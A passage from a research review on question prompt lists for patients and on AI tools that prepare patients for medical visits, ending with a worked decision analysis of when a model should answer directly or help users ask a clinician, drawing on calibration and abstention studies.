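Perhaps a list adds little once a doctor has sincerely invited questions. If so, the doctors' invitations may have caused much of the increase in questions in the Australian palliative trial, because its control patients got no such invitation. This is a guess based on comparing two trials with very different lists. Arthur and colleagues also planned their trial around ratings of helpfulness, so it may have been too small to detect a modest increase in questions.

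"Endorsement" also meant something different in each of these trials. It was a letter in the surgical trial, a general invitation to ask questions in Texas, and a review of every question in the 2001 trial. The Texas doctors couldn't have reviewed the questions because they didn't know who had the list. In the Australian palliative trial, the doctors can hardly have gone through all 112 questions, because they would have had only about 20 seconds for each.

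### When patients don't choose the hard question

*Promoting End-of-Life Discussions in Advanced Cancer* (Rodenbach, Brandes and colleagues, 2017) analysed one of the most intensive programmes. The trial randomized 24 oncologists in western New York and included 170 patients with advanced cancer. Half of the oncologists received individual communication training. Their patients spent an hour with a social worker, who went through a question booklet with them and helped them choose the two or three topics that mattered most to them at the time. Most patients saw their oncologist the same day.

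In the programme group, 70% of patients or their relatives brought up something covered by the booklet, compared with 33% in the control group. The programme nearly tripled the share who brought up prognosis (14 of 84, compared with 5 of 86), but five out of six patients in the programme group still didn't.

The coaches' notes help explain why. Patients and relatives picked 262 topics in the coaching sessions, and only 20 were about prognosis or what to expect. Sixteen of those 20 came up in the visit. Patients often preferred practical matters such as medication and appointments. Asking people for their two or three most immediate concerns may even have led some to leave out prognosis.

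Some patients don't want to know how long they have left, and a question list has worked if it helps them say so. The booklet also contained statements for patients to make to their doctor, and four patients chose the one about preferring not to discuss this.

The doctors did not seem to be avoiding the subject. Oncologists responded to 139 of the 140 booklet topics that patients or relatives raised in the programme group, and to all 55 in the control group, where the doctors had no training. Rodenbach and colleagues infer that the patients' side of the programme made the difference. They may be right, but the trial can't confirm it, because the coached patients' doctors were trained too. The coders also knew which group each patient was in.

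Patients asked more questions, but the programme did not narrow the gap between their estimates of survival and their oncologists'. The researchers did not assess the quality of the discussions.

Eggly, Hamel and colleagues (2017), in *Randomized trial of a question prompt list to increase patient active participation*, compared usual care, a question brochure, and the brochure plus a coach for Black cancer patients and their oncologists. According to *A Review of Research on Disparities*, which covers this research group's work in Detroit, the trial had 114 patients who were considering chemotherapy, and the list increased both their active participation and the exchange of information about treatment. Observers rated both from video recordings. The result is useful because participation includes stating concerns and disagreeing with a plan as well as asking questions.

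### Comparing the explanations

Many of the proposed explanations come from comparing results between trials, which is much weaker evidence than a comparison within one.

| Trial | What the researchers randomized | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Butow and colleagues, 1994 | Sheet or no sheet | Same total, more questions about prognosis |
| Brown and colleagues, 1999 | Usual care, endorsed sheet, or endorsed sheet plus coaching | Medians of 8.5, 15 and 13 questions |
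| Brown and colleagues, 2001 | Sheet or no sheet; passive or proactive doctor | About 11 questions in every group |
| Australian palliative trial, 2007 | Endorsed list or usual care | 2.3 times as many questions |
| Eggly and colleagues, 2017 | Usual care, list, or list plus coach | More active participation with the list |
| Rodenbach and colleagues, 2017 | List, coaching and doctor training together, or usual care | 17.4 against 13.6 questions, not significant |
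| US surgical trial, 2020 | Mailed list and surgeon's letter, or usual care | No significant effect |
| Arthur and colleagues, 2023 | List or information sheet, with endorsement for everyone | No significant difference in questions |

Endorsement doesn't reliably distinguish the lists that worked from those that failed. Patients asked more questions in two trials with endorsed lists, but endorsed lists did not increase questions in the surgical and Texas trials. The 2001 trial found no effect of endorsement on the number of questions patients asked.

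Patients also say that a doctor's encouragement makes a list easier to use, both in the studies that Ramlakhan and colleagues reviewed and in Tracy and colleagues' interviews. The Italian oncologists' guideline, *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients*, recommends that oncologists encourage patients to use a list. Its evidence of better recall presumably includes the 2001 trial and, if so, shares that trial's weaknesses. Still, encouraging a patient takes only a sentence, so a clinic doesn't need strong evidence to try it.

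The length of the list doesn't explain much either. The longest list here had the largest effect, and Ramlakhan and colleagues found reports of benefits even from single-page lists with few questions. Patients do complain that long lists take time to read, and some feel overwhelmed. Arthur and colleagues suspect the 112 questions made the Australian visits seven minutes longer. But patients in those visits also asked more than twice as many questions, which alone could easily take seven minutes.

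None of these trials randomized when patients received the list. Patients want lists in advance, and 15 minutes in a waiting room is little time to decide whether to ask about dying. But the surgical brochure came before the day of the visit and had no clear effect. Patients who are mailed a list have more time to read it, but they may forget it before the visit.

Coaching has slightly better evidence, because the 1999 and Detroit trials randomly assigned some patients to receive it along with a list. The 1999 result is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit. The review *Exploring Communication Dynamics Between Patients and Healthcare Providers in Oncology* finds mixed results for coaching and suggests that patients may find it easier to go through a list with a relative than with a professional. If that is right, clinics could give the list to whoever comes to the appointment with the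 patient.

A list might also help most where patients ask few questions to begin with, though the 1999 trial counts against this. Roter's control patients asked 1.2 questions, while the 2001 patients asked 11 without any help. But in the 1999 trial, control patients asked a median of 8.5, and the same sheet was followed by a large increase. More likely, one or both of the 1999 and 2001 results are partly due to chance.

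The most common result was an increase in questions about prognosis. It appeared in the 1994, 2001 and 2007 trials and in the New York programme, and the 1999 trial pointed the same way. A natural explanation is that doctors often don't raise the subject themselves. Brown and colleagues cite an analysis of taped first consultations in which only 43% of patients with metastatic cancer heard anything about their prognosis. Since the New York oncologists nearly always responded when patients raised a topic, asking a question can get a patient information that the doctor would not have volunteered.

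If this explanation is right, a list should help most with doctors who rarely discuss prognosis. Brown and colleagues tested this and found no such difference, but they had only nine doctors to divide into two groups, so they could have detected only a very large difference.

### Does the doctor have time to answer?

A question list can't make up for a doctor who has no time or no answer. Tracy and colleagues interviewed 31 Australians over about three months and introduced them to a three-question list and an online tool with 101 different questions. Some participants were unsure what to ask. One said, "I don't know how to ask things, so I don't." A list might help that person. Others held back because the visit felt rushed, the doctor didn't seem interested or they didn't want to waste the doctor's time. A list helps much less with those problems, and it could make a rushed visit feel more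 rushed.

Ramlakhan and colleagues report similar barriers, including doctors who could not answer the questions on the list. Clinicians wanted training in how to use the lists and respond to the questions. That is a reasonable request, since a list creates work for the person who has to answer it.

Whether a question list works sometimes depends on what is available to the patient. Good questions about clinical trials can't help a man join one if no suitable trial is open. Eggly, Senft and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing multilevel barriers to clinical trial participation among Black and White men*, tested a list of questions about joining clinical trials for prostate cancer. They followed patients for two years and randomized only those who became potentially eligible for an open trial.

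The length of the visit may also matter, but this is another guess, because none of the trials above randomized it. The Australian palliative visits lasted more than half an hour even without a list, which may be one reason patients could ask so many questions. The same booklet might produce a very different result in a seven-minute appointment.

Researchers could test endorsement much better without a huge trial. Every patient would get a list, and doctors would go through it with some patients, chosen at random, learning which ones only just before each visit. Each doctor would see patients in both groups, so differences between doctors in specialty and manner would cancel out. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 patients per group.

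The main risk is that doctors who get used to encouraging questions can't stop when they see patients without a sheet. The 2001 trial is mildly reassuring, since the proactive doctors' patients without a sheet asked about as many questions as those doctors' patients had before the trial. If doctors couldn't stop, researchers would have to randomize doctors instead of patients. With ten patients per doctor, and a tenth of the variation coming from differences between doctors, they would need about 66 doctors.

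## Can an AI system prepare patients to ask better questions?

AI systems can write sensible questions for a particular patient, and a well-designed one makes patients feel better prepared for a visit than an ordinary chatbot does. The trials so far haven't shown that those patients then ask better questions.

A chatbot can ask why a patient is seeing the doctor and suggest questions that fit, even if the patient has no diagnosis yet. A printed list gives everyone the same questions, and somebody has to write and test it first.

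Many people already use AI to prepare for medical visits. In a West Health and Gallup poll reported in Physicians Practice's *7 ways to handle the patient who brought AI to the visit* (2026), 59% of recent users turned to AI before a visit, and 46% said it made them more confident asking a provider questions. Tan and colleagues cite Gallup data showing that about a quarter of US adults are recent users, so roughly 15% of adults have used AI to prepare for a visit.

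Users' accounts are mostly favourable. In the diary and interview study *More than Decision Support* (2026), one patient said AI had taught them to describe flare-ups and food triggers precisely, and another had learned to press a doctor for a more definite answer. Participants in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* usually described AI as a way to prepare for seeing a doctor rather than a replacement for one. But people who find AI useless tend to stop using it, so users' accounts can't show how well this kind of preparation works.

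### How a model writes a question list

Early work in this area helped patients write messages to their doctors. Liu and colleagues trained a model called CLAIR on nearly half a million messages between patients and providers to draft replies. In a 2024 study, the same group had a language model suggest follow-up questions for patients to answer before they sent a message. According to *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2026), this made the messages less ambiguous and reduced the need for back-and-forth. But asking someone with a sore knee when the pain began, for example, helps the doctor without giving the patient anything to ask.

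He and colleagues wanted questions patients could ask their doctor about their lab results. They started with nine patient profiles based on anonymized Florida health records. Each profile listed the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and latest lab results, along with diagnoses and drugs recorded within six months of the tests. All nine patients were 69 or older and had conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease.

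GPT-4o then generated questions from the profile. The first version of the prompt specified four questions about every lab test, ranked by urgency, and produced between 34 and 48 questions per patient. Family physicians judged about 90% of them clinically valid, but some were plainly wrong, such as those that linked a patient's insulin to the level of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone.

The second version restricted the model to 37 tests that matter most for older adults, with a focus on abnormal results. The model had to connect each result to the patient's diagnoses and drugs, use a sixth-grade reading level, and write no more than 20 questions. The third version added examples of questions that the physicians had rated well or badly.

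One profile described a 78-year-old man with an eGFR of 37, well below the 54 in the earlier example. The first prompt produced a question about which symptoms might show that his kidneys were getting worse. The second produced one about whether the low number meant worsening kidney function and whether he should change any medication, given his diabetes and a kidney cyst. The second question is better for a short visit because the answer could change his treatment.

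However, the model had only the latest results, which couldn't show whether 37 was a sudden drop or the man's usual reading. This is a serious limitation for kidney disease, where the diagnosis depends on more than one reading. A system connected to the full record could fairly easily check earlier readings.

Some errors remained in all three versions. A few questions assumed a condition that wasn't in the profile, with phrases like "especially considering my diabetes". Another suggested a vitamin D test for no apparent reason. He and colleagues found no invented lab values and nothing clearly unsafe, but a patient who reads "my diabetes" on a list from her own clinic may well conclude that she has diabetes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes like this.

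The physicians also disagreed about what makes a good question, a problem that a better model would not solve. In the last round, two of them judged 97% and 100% of GPT-4o's questions valid, while the third judged only 74% valid. For two of the three qualities they scored from 1 to 5, their agreement was no better than chance. The third physician also scored questions from a much smaller model, LLaMA 3.2, as more significant for the patient's health than GPT-4o's, but judged fewer of them valid (43%, against 61% of GPT-4o's for the same patients). With only three physicians, it is hard to say how common such disagreement is, but a claim that AI writes "better" questions depends a lot on who is judging.

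Patients found GPT-4o's questions fairly useful. Each of 134 people read ten of the 30 questions, which were about an imaginary patient, and about two thirds of the 30 scored at least 3.5 out of 5 for usefulness. One of the favourites was about which warning signs of failing kidneys to watch for at home. The researchers had picked questions that the physicians liked, so a typical list would probably score lower.

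He and colleagues also raise a risk that printed lists share to some extent. A doctor who hears a polished, technical question may overestimate how much the patient understands and give an answer the patient can't follow. The patient may then be too embarrassed to ask what it meant. They suggest, as one remedy, telling clinicians that AI may have helped with the questions.

### The Google trial

Tan and colleagues ran the largest randomized test of AI visit preparation focused on what patients will ask. It took place in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. Testing with real users matters because a model can do well alone and still help people very little. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in under 34.5%.

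The visit-preparation agent works through five steps:

1. It asks about the type of visit, the symptoms and the relevant medical history.
2. It explains what will probably happen, including questions the doctor may ask and tests the doctor may order.
3. It answers general health questions and explains medical terms.
4. It suggests questions and topics to raise, including alternatives to a treatment and what to do if the treatment fails.
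5. It writes a summary that the patient can take to the visit, and updates it after every turn.

The researchers tested two versions. The standard one asked one question at a time, and the concise one was designed to keep replies under 70 words. The two versions produced similar results, so the researchers combined them in the main analysis.

The control group used a chatbot built on the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a short prompt with instructions to respond as it normally would, keep to health topics, avoid medical advice and write a summary. The prompt gave "Questions to Ask Your Doctor" as an example of a section heading, so the control group could get a list of questions too. The trial therefore compared a detailed prompt with a minimal one, a much narrower comparison than AI preparation against none.

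Of the 5,960 people who consented and entered the randomization, 1,656 started a conversation. The researchers then excluded conversations that were empty, had nothing to do with health, started elsewhere in the app or came from ineligible people. That left 866 conversations from 802 people.

| Stage | Control chatbot | Visit-preparation agent |
|---|---|---|
| People who started | 321 | 1,335 |
| People analysed | 135 | 667 |
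| Conversations analysed | 141 | 725 |
| Conversations that covered all the patient's goals | 83 | 417 |
| Replies to the survey straight afterwards | 79 | 381 |
| Replies from people who had seen a clinician by day 14 | 13 | 46 |

The researchers deliberately made the groups uneven, assigning four people to the agent for every one in the control group. The exclusions are more of a concern, because randomized groups can stop being comparable if researchers drop people from one more often than from the other. Of the participants who started, the researchers kept 50% in the agent group and 42% in the control group. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. One plausible reason is that the agent opens by asking about the visit, which could turn an idle tap into a usable conversation. The remaining groups differed somewhat, with 35% of conversations in the agent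 group about a specialist visit, compared with 23% in the control group.

The main results nevertheless favour the agent:

| Outcome | Control chatbot | Visit-preparation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Patient felt confident about making the most of the visit | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Patient was satisfied with the tool | 62.0% | 74.0% |
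| Clinician rated every step comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinician rated every step safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |

All these differences except the one for safety are statistically significant. The control group was small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gain in feeling prepared runs from 5 to 29 percentage points.

After Tan and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, type of visit, disease and the content of the conversation, the agent's users were still more likely to feel prepared, know what to ask and be satisfied. The gain in confidence about making the most of the visit was no longer statistically significant.

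For the clinical ratings, three primary care doctors read 272 completed conversations without knowing how the study worked. A conversation counted as comprehensive only if the doctor scored every relevant step 4 or 5 out of 5. This standard favors the agent, which had instructions for every step, while the control chatbot had almost none. Only one doctor rated each conversation. That matters less for comparing the groups, because each group's conversations were split equally among the doctors, but He and colleagues' results suggest that different doctors could have produced quite different percentages.

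The agent's weakest step on safety was its opening questions, which clinicians rated safe in 94.2% of conversations, compared with 97.6% for the control chatbot. That difference could easily be due to chance. To be rated safe, the agent had to tell anyone with alarming symptoms to seek care immediately. Any tool that prepares people for a future appointment must do this, because some of them need care sooner.

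### Did the questions get better?

The trial gives little reason to think the agent's questions were more complete. Clinicians rated its suggested topics comprehensive in 89.0% of conversations, compared with 88.5% for the control chatbot. The agent's overall advantage in comprehensiveness came from the other four steps. Apparently, an ordinary chatbot writes a fairly complete list of questions when told to summarize a conversation for a doctor's visit.

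The agent's topics fit the patients better. Clinicians judged that the topics properly reflected the person's health information in 98.9% of conversations, compared with 92.3% for the control chatbot. The improvement was small because the control was already doing well.

It is therefore a little surprising that the agent raised patients' confidence about what to ask by 14 points. Better tailoring could explain some of it. Talking through the visit step by step might also help people remember their questions. Another possible explanation is tone, since the agent, unlike the control, was prompted to be compassionate, supportive and empowering. People may feel more confident after an encouraging conversation even if their questions are no better.

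Tan and colleagues also found no significant correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, and concluded that patient satisfaction doesn't prove clinical quality. They are probably right, but they tested whether any correlation was clearly above 0.3, so they could have missed a weak one. Clinicians also rated nearly all the conversations highly on several measures, which left little variation for patients' ratings to correlate with.

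Little is known about what happened in the doctor's office, because nobody recorded the visits or asked the doctors about them. Of the 95 people who answered the two-week follow-up survey, 59 had seen a clinician. Among those 59, 33 of the 46 agent users (71.7%) said they had raised the topics they prepared, compared with 9 of the 13 people in the control group (69.2%). The data are consistent with anything from a 26-point decrease to a 31-point increase, so they can't show whether the agent made a difference.

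Even a clear benefit would have been hard to attribute to question support, because the agent also taught people about their health. Its prompt allowed it to answer general medical questions that needed no clinical judgement. A patient who knows what a test measures can ask better questions about it, and may feel prepared without having any questions. The researchers could have separated the effects of teaching and question support by adding a version that only helped with questions. They didn't include a group with a printed list or a group with no help, so the trial can't be compared directly with the older ones.

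The participants were also unusual. They used Android phones and a health app, chose to join a study, and probably knew more about technology and health than most patients. The trial excluded people who were pregnant or had mental health disorders or sexually transmitted infections. Some of those excluded might have gained a lot from help asking embarrassing questions.

### Chatbots that question the patient instead

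Other medical chatbots prepare the doctor. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested one called PreA at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. PreA asks patients about their symptoms and history, then writes a referral report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial randomized patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. The analysis included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

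Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. Staff help made no significant difference. The 76-second reduction is large for such a short visit, and doctors spent only about 11 more seconds on the report. But patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time rose by more than two minutes.

PreA does nearly the reverse of a question list, because it moves information from the patient to the doctor. The specialists who found it useful for making decisions mostly valued its preliminary diagnoses and the time it saved in taking a history. The trial measured how patients felt about the conversation, but not what they asked or learned.

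When taking a patient's history goes faster, the doctor can spend the time saved on the patient's questions or on seeing more patients. Doctors in the trial seem to have used at least some of it to see more patients. They saw 28.5 per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside the trial. That comparison wasn't randomized, so the doctors in the trial may have been quicker anyway.

Patients still rated ease of communication higher with PreA (3.99 out of 5) than without it (3.44), and their satisfaction rose by a similar amount, about 0.7 standard deviations. In the older trials, help with asking questions raised satisfaction by only 0.09. Perhaps patients care more about a doctor who already knows their story than about having a list of questions. But they knew whether they had used the chatbot, which can easily inflate ratings, and not having to start from the beginning makes a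 big difference in a four-minute visit.

An AI report could also steer the doctor. Tao and colleagues tested whether software could tell notes by doctors who had seen PreA's report from notes by those who hadn't, and it did little better than guessing. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's report wholesale, though the test could miss influence in a small number of cases. In *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, Chitla, Cui and Li (2026) registered another field experiment in China that will test for distorted decisions more directly. Its other listed outcomes are consultation length and the number of patients doctors see, so it is unlikely to reveal much about patients' questions.

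In Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, patients do get help with asking, but the chatbot is also the one that answers. The trial had 2,113 participants in 11 Chinese provinces. Before consulting a medical chatbot, half of them watched short videos, 30 seconds or less each, about how to start the conversation, manage the time, steer it towards what they wanted and end it. Assessors who didn't know which group people were in then judged from the transcripts how aware they were of their own health needs. People who had watched the videos scored 2.95, and the others scored 2.34. The standardized difference is

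(2.95 − 2.34) / 1.12 ≈ 0.54,

which is moderate. People aged 40 or over gained twice as much as younger ones.

This is encouraging for coaching, since a few short videos cost far less than an hour with a social worker. But a chatbot never looks rushed and people don't worry about wasting its time, so the videos may help less with a busy doctor. People who watched the videos also wrote and received more text, which gave assessors more places to find signs of awareness. Users rated the chatbot about equally useful with the videos (4.21) and without them (4.09).

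Li and colleagues didn't include a group that saw a doctor, partly because there were too few doctors. China has 2.77 general practitioners for every 10,000 people, compared with 12.8 in Western Europe. Where patients can't reach a doctor, the chatbot may be the best source they have.

### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have compared AI-written questions with a printed list and recorded the consultations that followed, though He and colleagues call for a direct comparison of the two kinds of list. The closest design may be *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, a randomized trial in which patients with problems such as incontinence and prolapse used ChatGPT before the visit, used it afterwards, or received usual care without it. But the trial measured decisional conflict (how unsure people feel about a choice), so it can't show whether the chatbot changed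 what patients asked.

An AI might not prepare patients better than a printed list does. A printed list can draw on other patients' experience and include a question about dying or sex that the reader would never have typed into a chatbot. When patients want help with questions, the Google agent's prompt calls for the three most important ones. The New York cancer programme did something similar with a human coach, and patients mostly chose practical matters over prognosis. An AI could still mention the hard questions, and the Google prompt does list prognosis among the concerns to consider.

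Using a chatbot also takes more effort than reading a page of questions, which takes a minute or two. Even among the conversations that Tan and colleagues analysed, 42% ended before the agent or control chatbot had covered everything the person wanted. But many patients ignore printed lists, and a chatbot can help people whose problem doesn't fit any existing list.

A good trial would randomly assign patients to get no help, a printed list of questions, AI-written questions alone, or the same AI-written questions with explanations. Comparing the last two groups would show how much of the benefit comes from health information. Coders who didn't know which group each patient was in would listen to recordings of the appointments. To measure quality as well as quantity, several physicians could read each patient's record beforehand and agree on the three things that patient most needed to find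 out. The coders would then check whether the patient found them out, counting those the doctor brought up first.

Such a trial is feasible. Helping patients ask questions has raised the number they ask by about 0.27 standard deviations. If AI-written questions doubled that effect, researchers would need about 215 patients per group to detect the advantage over a printed list. They should recruit in clinics, because only 59 of the 866 conversations in the Google trial led to a report of a visit within two weeks. At that rate, filling two groups of 215 would take more than 6,000 conversations.

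## When a model may be wrong, should it answer or help the user ask someone else?

A model should answer when it is reliable enough on the question, and the required reliability should be higher when the user can easily ask someone better. In the worked example below, a direct answer beats a list of good questions only if the model is right more than 83% of the time. Several frontier models scored close to that on a recent test of medical triage, so small changes in the assumptions can change which option is better.

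The case for question support is that a model may be able to identify the questions that matter even when it can't answer them, and that a poor question usually does less harm than a wrong answer. The woman with the eGFR of 54 loses little by asking a pointless question, but she may skip the repeat test if an assistant wrongly reassures her.

### A worked example

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs 2, and no answer is worth 0. The source is right 95% of the time, so asking it is worth

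0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85

on average. Each visit costs 0.05, which leaves 0.80. If 60% of users reach the source, question support is worth

0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48.

A direct answer that is right with probability p is worth

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2,

which is more than 0.48 when p is above 0.83. The model can therefore be 12 percentage points less reliable than the source and still be the better choice, because four in ten users never reach the source. The bar rises with the stakes. If a wrong answer cost 9 instead of 2, the model would have to be right 93% of the time.

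Most real assistants give an answer and suggest questions too. Let v be the share of all users who still check with the source after reading the answer, and suppose the source's answer then replaces the model's. The combination is worth

0.80v + (3p − 2)(1 − v).

At p = 0.8, giving an answer with the questions beats giving questions alone if v, the share of people who still go to the source, is above 0.2. Questions alone would send 60% of people to the source, so the combination would break even if the answer kept two thirds of them from going. At p = 0.6, v would have to exceed 0.68, so adding an answer would help only if it sent more people to the source than questions alone would.

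The switch happens at p = 2/3, where an unchecked answer is worth the same as no answer. A clinic can tolerate some loss of checking when p is higher, but when p is lower, each person who reads the answer and stays at home is worse off than if the assistant had said nothing.

Access to the source changes these results a lot:

| Users who reach the source | Value of question support | Direct answer wins if p is above | v needed for answer plus questions to beat questions alone, p = 0.8 | Same, p = 0.6 |
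|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.67 | any | impossible |
| 30% | 0.24 | 0.75 | any | 0.44 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

All the payoffs are invented, and some of the other assumptions are doubtful. One is that the questions are good enough for the source to reach its usual 95%. If bad questions lowered that to 80%, question support would be worth only 0.21, and a direct answer would be better whenever p is above 0.74.

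The example also assumes that people are as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one. The combination would do better if they mostly checked the wrong ones, but it is not clear that they can tell which those are. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patients' questions. The physicians rated some chatbots clearly higher than others, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. Ten people is a tiny sample, but the result fits the common worry that a fluent wrong answer looks much like a fluent right one. Other experiments have measured how the assistant's design affects how many people check.

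Finally, the source the user consults has to reach its answer independently. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians who assess skin conditions, using questions where the model's answer or its citations were sometimes wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when they shouldn't have. In the worked example, a doctor who repeats the answer of a model with p = 0.8 is worth less than the model alone, because the patient gets the same answer and also pays for the visit.

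### Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

To apply a rule like "answer above 83%", a model needs a good estimate of p for each question. A model is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and likewise at other confidence levels. Declining to answer is called abstention.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the standard rule for when to abstain. If a wrong answer costs L and abstaining is worth 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above

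L / (1 + L).

For L = 2, this threshold is 2/3, the same as in the top row of the table, where nobody can reach a source. If the alternative to answering is worth a instead of 0, the threshold rises to (L + a) / (1 + L). With a = 0.48, it is again 83%. So a model that abstains perfectly by exam rules will still answer too often for someone who has a good doctor.

The same work tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions, with the scoring rule written into each question. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

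A simple fix was to have the model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. When the questions stated no scoring rule, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, while its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. If each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 2, its average score would rise from −0.39 to 0.14. But the improved version would rank lower on most leaderboards because they count only right answers, so developers have little reason to adopt it.

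*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were no better at abstaining than smaller ones, and that training models to reason made them worse at it, even though they got more answers right. A carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) helped. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often registered internally that a problem had no answer but failed to say so. This suggests that part of the problem is what training rewards, which developers can change.

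Newer models do much better. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of hard factual questions in fields such as health and law, scores models by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the frontier models of the time scored only slightly above 0. The company has since made the test harder by removing questions that most models could answer, yet the best score is now 67, from Claude Fable 5.2.

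Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong and decline or only partly answer the other 9%. When it commits to an answer, it is right about 87% of the time. On the payoffs above it would earn

0.79 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.55,

slightly more than the 0.48 from question support. If it gave useful questions whenever it declined, the total would rise to about 0.59. Answering when confident and offering questions otherwise is better than doing either all the time.

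The score also shows that the model still guesses often. When it can't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining. Two Gemini 4 models do so only 4% of the time, so developers can evidently make a model that rarely guesses, but neither of the two has the highest accuracy or net score.

All of these tests use questions with a known answer. We can learn less from them about a patient's own case, where the missing fact may be one that nobody has measured yet.

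### Can a model tell which questions matter?

The argument for helping users ask questions depends on models being good at finding the right question, and it is uncertain whether they are. Researchers have mostly tested this ability on logic and maths problems with a missing piece of information, where the model has to choose what to ask for.

In *QuestBench* (2025), models could often solve the complete version of a problem but fail to identify what was missing from the incomplete version. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found that models almost always detected that something was missing, treating fewer than 1% of incomplete logic problems as complete. But they had trouble working out how much was missing, and even more trouble working out what it was. They often did better when they could ask questions over several turns instead of all at once, which is a point in favour of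 a conversation over a list of questions.

Models can also learn to ask too much. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) describes a model trained only on incomplete problems. It asked for more information every time, even when the problem was complete, and solved none of the complete problems. A model trained on both kinds asked for more information on 4% of complete problems and 78% of problems with a missing premise. An assistant that always sends people to a doctor would make the same mistake as the first model.

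For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four scripts in which a patient starts with a vague message and mentions the danger signs only later. In one, the patient is throwing up and suspects food poisoning. The patient later reports diabetes, a skipped insulin dose and strange breathing, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency.

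The researchers ran the scripts on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 combinations of script and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. For the vomiting patient, none of the three first replies included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines.

They then added an instruction to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice. With this instruction, no model gave home-care advice first. But only one asked the vomiting patient about other medical conditions, and none asked specifically about diabetes or insulin. In a further test, another AI played the patient and revealed only what the model asked about. It revealed the diabetes in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it.

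When the patient did mention the skipped insulin, every model recognized the danger. The models had the medical knowledge but didn't ask the question they needed to, which is the reverse of what the case for question support assumes. They did better with a patient whose sore calf was a possible sign of a blood clot, and the long car ride came out in all six runs. The study used four scripts and ran each combination once, so it can show that such failures happen but not how often.

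The harm from a missing question depends on whom the user asks next, so helping users form questions is safest when they take them to someone who will ask questions too. A doctor would probably ask the vomiting patient about diabetes. If the patient read a web page about food poisoning instead, diabetes wouldn't come up, and a neat list of questions about fluids and bland food could make the patient more confident that nothing else matters.

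### Good answers that get lost

In the worked example, p is the chance that the user ends up believing the right answer, which can be far below the model's accuracy. The clearest evidence is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford.

The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden, very severe headache. For each problem, participants had to name conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

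| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right action no more often than the control group did, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

Users often missed the right answer, for two reasons. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of the conversations, compared with nearly all cases when given the full description. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the user never supplied it. Second, about half of the people who had seen a relevant condition did not include one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation,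 only about a third of them right, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors take a history. That is a good reason to send people to a doctor, but the same lack of knowledge limits how well an assistant can choose questions for them. For example, if a user doesn't mention a stiff neck, the assistant can't suggest asking the doctor about it.

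The models date from 2024, and the participants were imagining symptoms instead of having them. Newer models are more capable and may ask better questions. But Bean and colleagues found that neither exam scores nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well people would do. Simulated patients using the same models named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. A newer model's better test scores are therefore weak evidence that the gap has closed.

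### Newer tests of medical advice

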